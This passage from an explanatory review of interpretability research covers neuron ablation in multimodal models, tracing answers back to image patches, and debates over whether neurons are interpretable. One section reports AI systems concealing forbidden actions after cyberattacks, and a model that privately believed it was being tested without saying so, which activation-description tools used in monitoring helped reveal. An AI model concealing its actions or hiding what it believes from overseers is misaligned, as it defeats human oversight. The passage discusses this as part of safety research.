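| Highest average activation | 6.8 | 8.9 | 22.1 | 12.0 |
| Random neurons | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Choosing the right heads matters, since random heads gave much smaller drops. The comparison with average activation is less reliable. The paper lists the same drops on the text-reading task for both models, to two decimals, for all three of its activation-based methods. That looks like a copying error, so their averages may be wrong. Unlike HONES, these methods also don't use the correct answers. On image questions, a gradient-based method that scores neurons by their effect on the answer came closer to HONES,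 with drops of 20.8% on LLaVA and 24.5% on Qwen.

HONES chooses one set of neurons per task and tests it on new images, so the choice can't reveal the answer to a particular question. This avoids a weakness of the Neuron Path experiments on ViTs, which used each test image's own label to choose the neurons to remove.

Neurons shared by several tasks tended to matter more than those specific to one task, especially when the shared tasks included image questions. Wang and colleagues also learned a scaling factor for each neuron in the most influential group, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This raised LLaVA's average score over the four tasks from 0.572 to 0.595 and Qwen's from 0.626 to 0.640, while scaling random neurons had almost no effect. On other datasets, the same factors raised LLaVA's average by only 0.005 and Qwen's by only 0.003.

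### From an answer back to the image

HONES doesn't show which patches an answer depended on. Tracing a word of the answer back to the image takes two stages, first from the word to the image tokens inside the language model, and then from those tokens through the visual encoder to the pixels. If the encoder is a ViT, each image token already mixes content from many patches, so stopping after the first stage repeats the mistake of reading last-layer attention as a map of the image.

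Schaffer and colleagues report that researchers have also extended the logit lens to the image tokens of multimodal models. As in a ViT, a token that decodes as "pelican" may not have drawn that information from its own part of the photograph, and the model may not have used it in its answer. Masking the pixels and comparing the probability of the same answer would directly test whether the answer depends on them. For a long answer, the wording must stay fixed, because otherwise the model may write a different sentence, and the two probabilities would not be comparable.

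### What should carry over

Findings about ViTs are most likely to hold in larger models when they follow from operations that both share. Layer normalization cancels Input×Gradient scores in both text models and ViTs, and attention weights explain little in either unless one knows what the heads pass on. Ablating a single unit can also mislead in any network with backup units. Sparse features should also depend on the training run in larger models, since researchers have found this dependence in both text models and ViTs.

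The claim that active neurons are not necessarily important holds only partly in multimodal models. Removing the most active neuron from each layer barely affected three ViTs, whereas removing the most active 1% of neurons clearly harmed both multimodal models. The two results don't conflict, because the second test removed a far larger share of the neurons.

Inverted patch maps depend more on the architecture and training. CLIP's maps come from comparing patch tokens with text vectors, so a multimodal model that learns its own connection between the patch tokens and the language model won't necessarily show the inversion. It could still have the long background tokens. If its ViT stores information about the whole image in a patch of plain sky, a heatmap over image tokens may highlight the sky for an answer about the pelican.

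Results about masking are also specific to images. ViTs tolerate missing patches partly because images are redundant, so their tolerance is not evidence that a language model would tolerate missing words.

### A change of priorities and an objection

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable components. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was shifting towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Lindsey also cites more urgent concerns. Newer models complete more tasks without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to conceal forbidden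 actions, and investigators need to know what led to such behavior.

Translating a model's activity into text has proved easier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description can be plausible but wrong, and the team checked its findings with other methods. Such tools now support Anthropic's production monitors, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

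Google DeepMind's team had described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons can be understood without sparse autoencoders. Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), a convolutional network whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated concepts.

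Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron's positive and negative activations appear to count as separate poles. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says that the figure depends on what counts as one job and on how far one looks into weak activations. In 2023, an OpenAI project had rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls Cammarata's work important but notes that the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

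Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the argument some independent support. They found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features, and they traced circuits directly between neurons. A short list of neurons is easier to study, but it explains the computation only if each neuron's role is clear.

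Clearer neurons would weaken the argument that a full account is too difficult, but not the argument from urgency. The question is still open for ViTs, because Cammarata's retrained image model is convolutional and the ViT study in which features clearly outperformed "neurons" apparently used single entries of the residual stream as its neurons. Repeating that study's blind ratings and circuit tests with MLP neurons would show whether sparse autoencoders are as necessary for explaining ViTs as it suggests.
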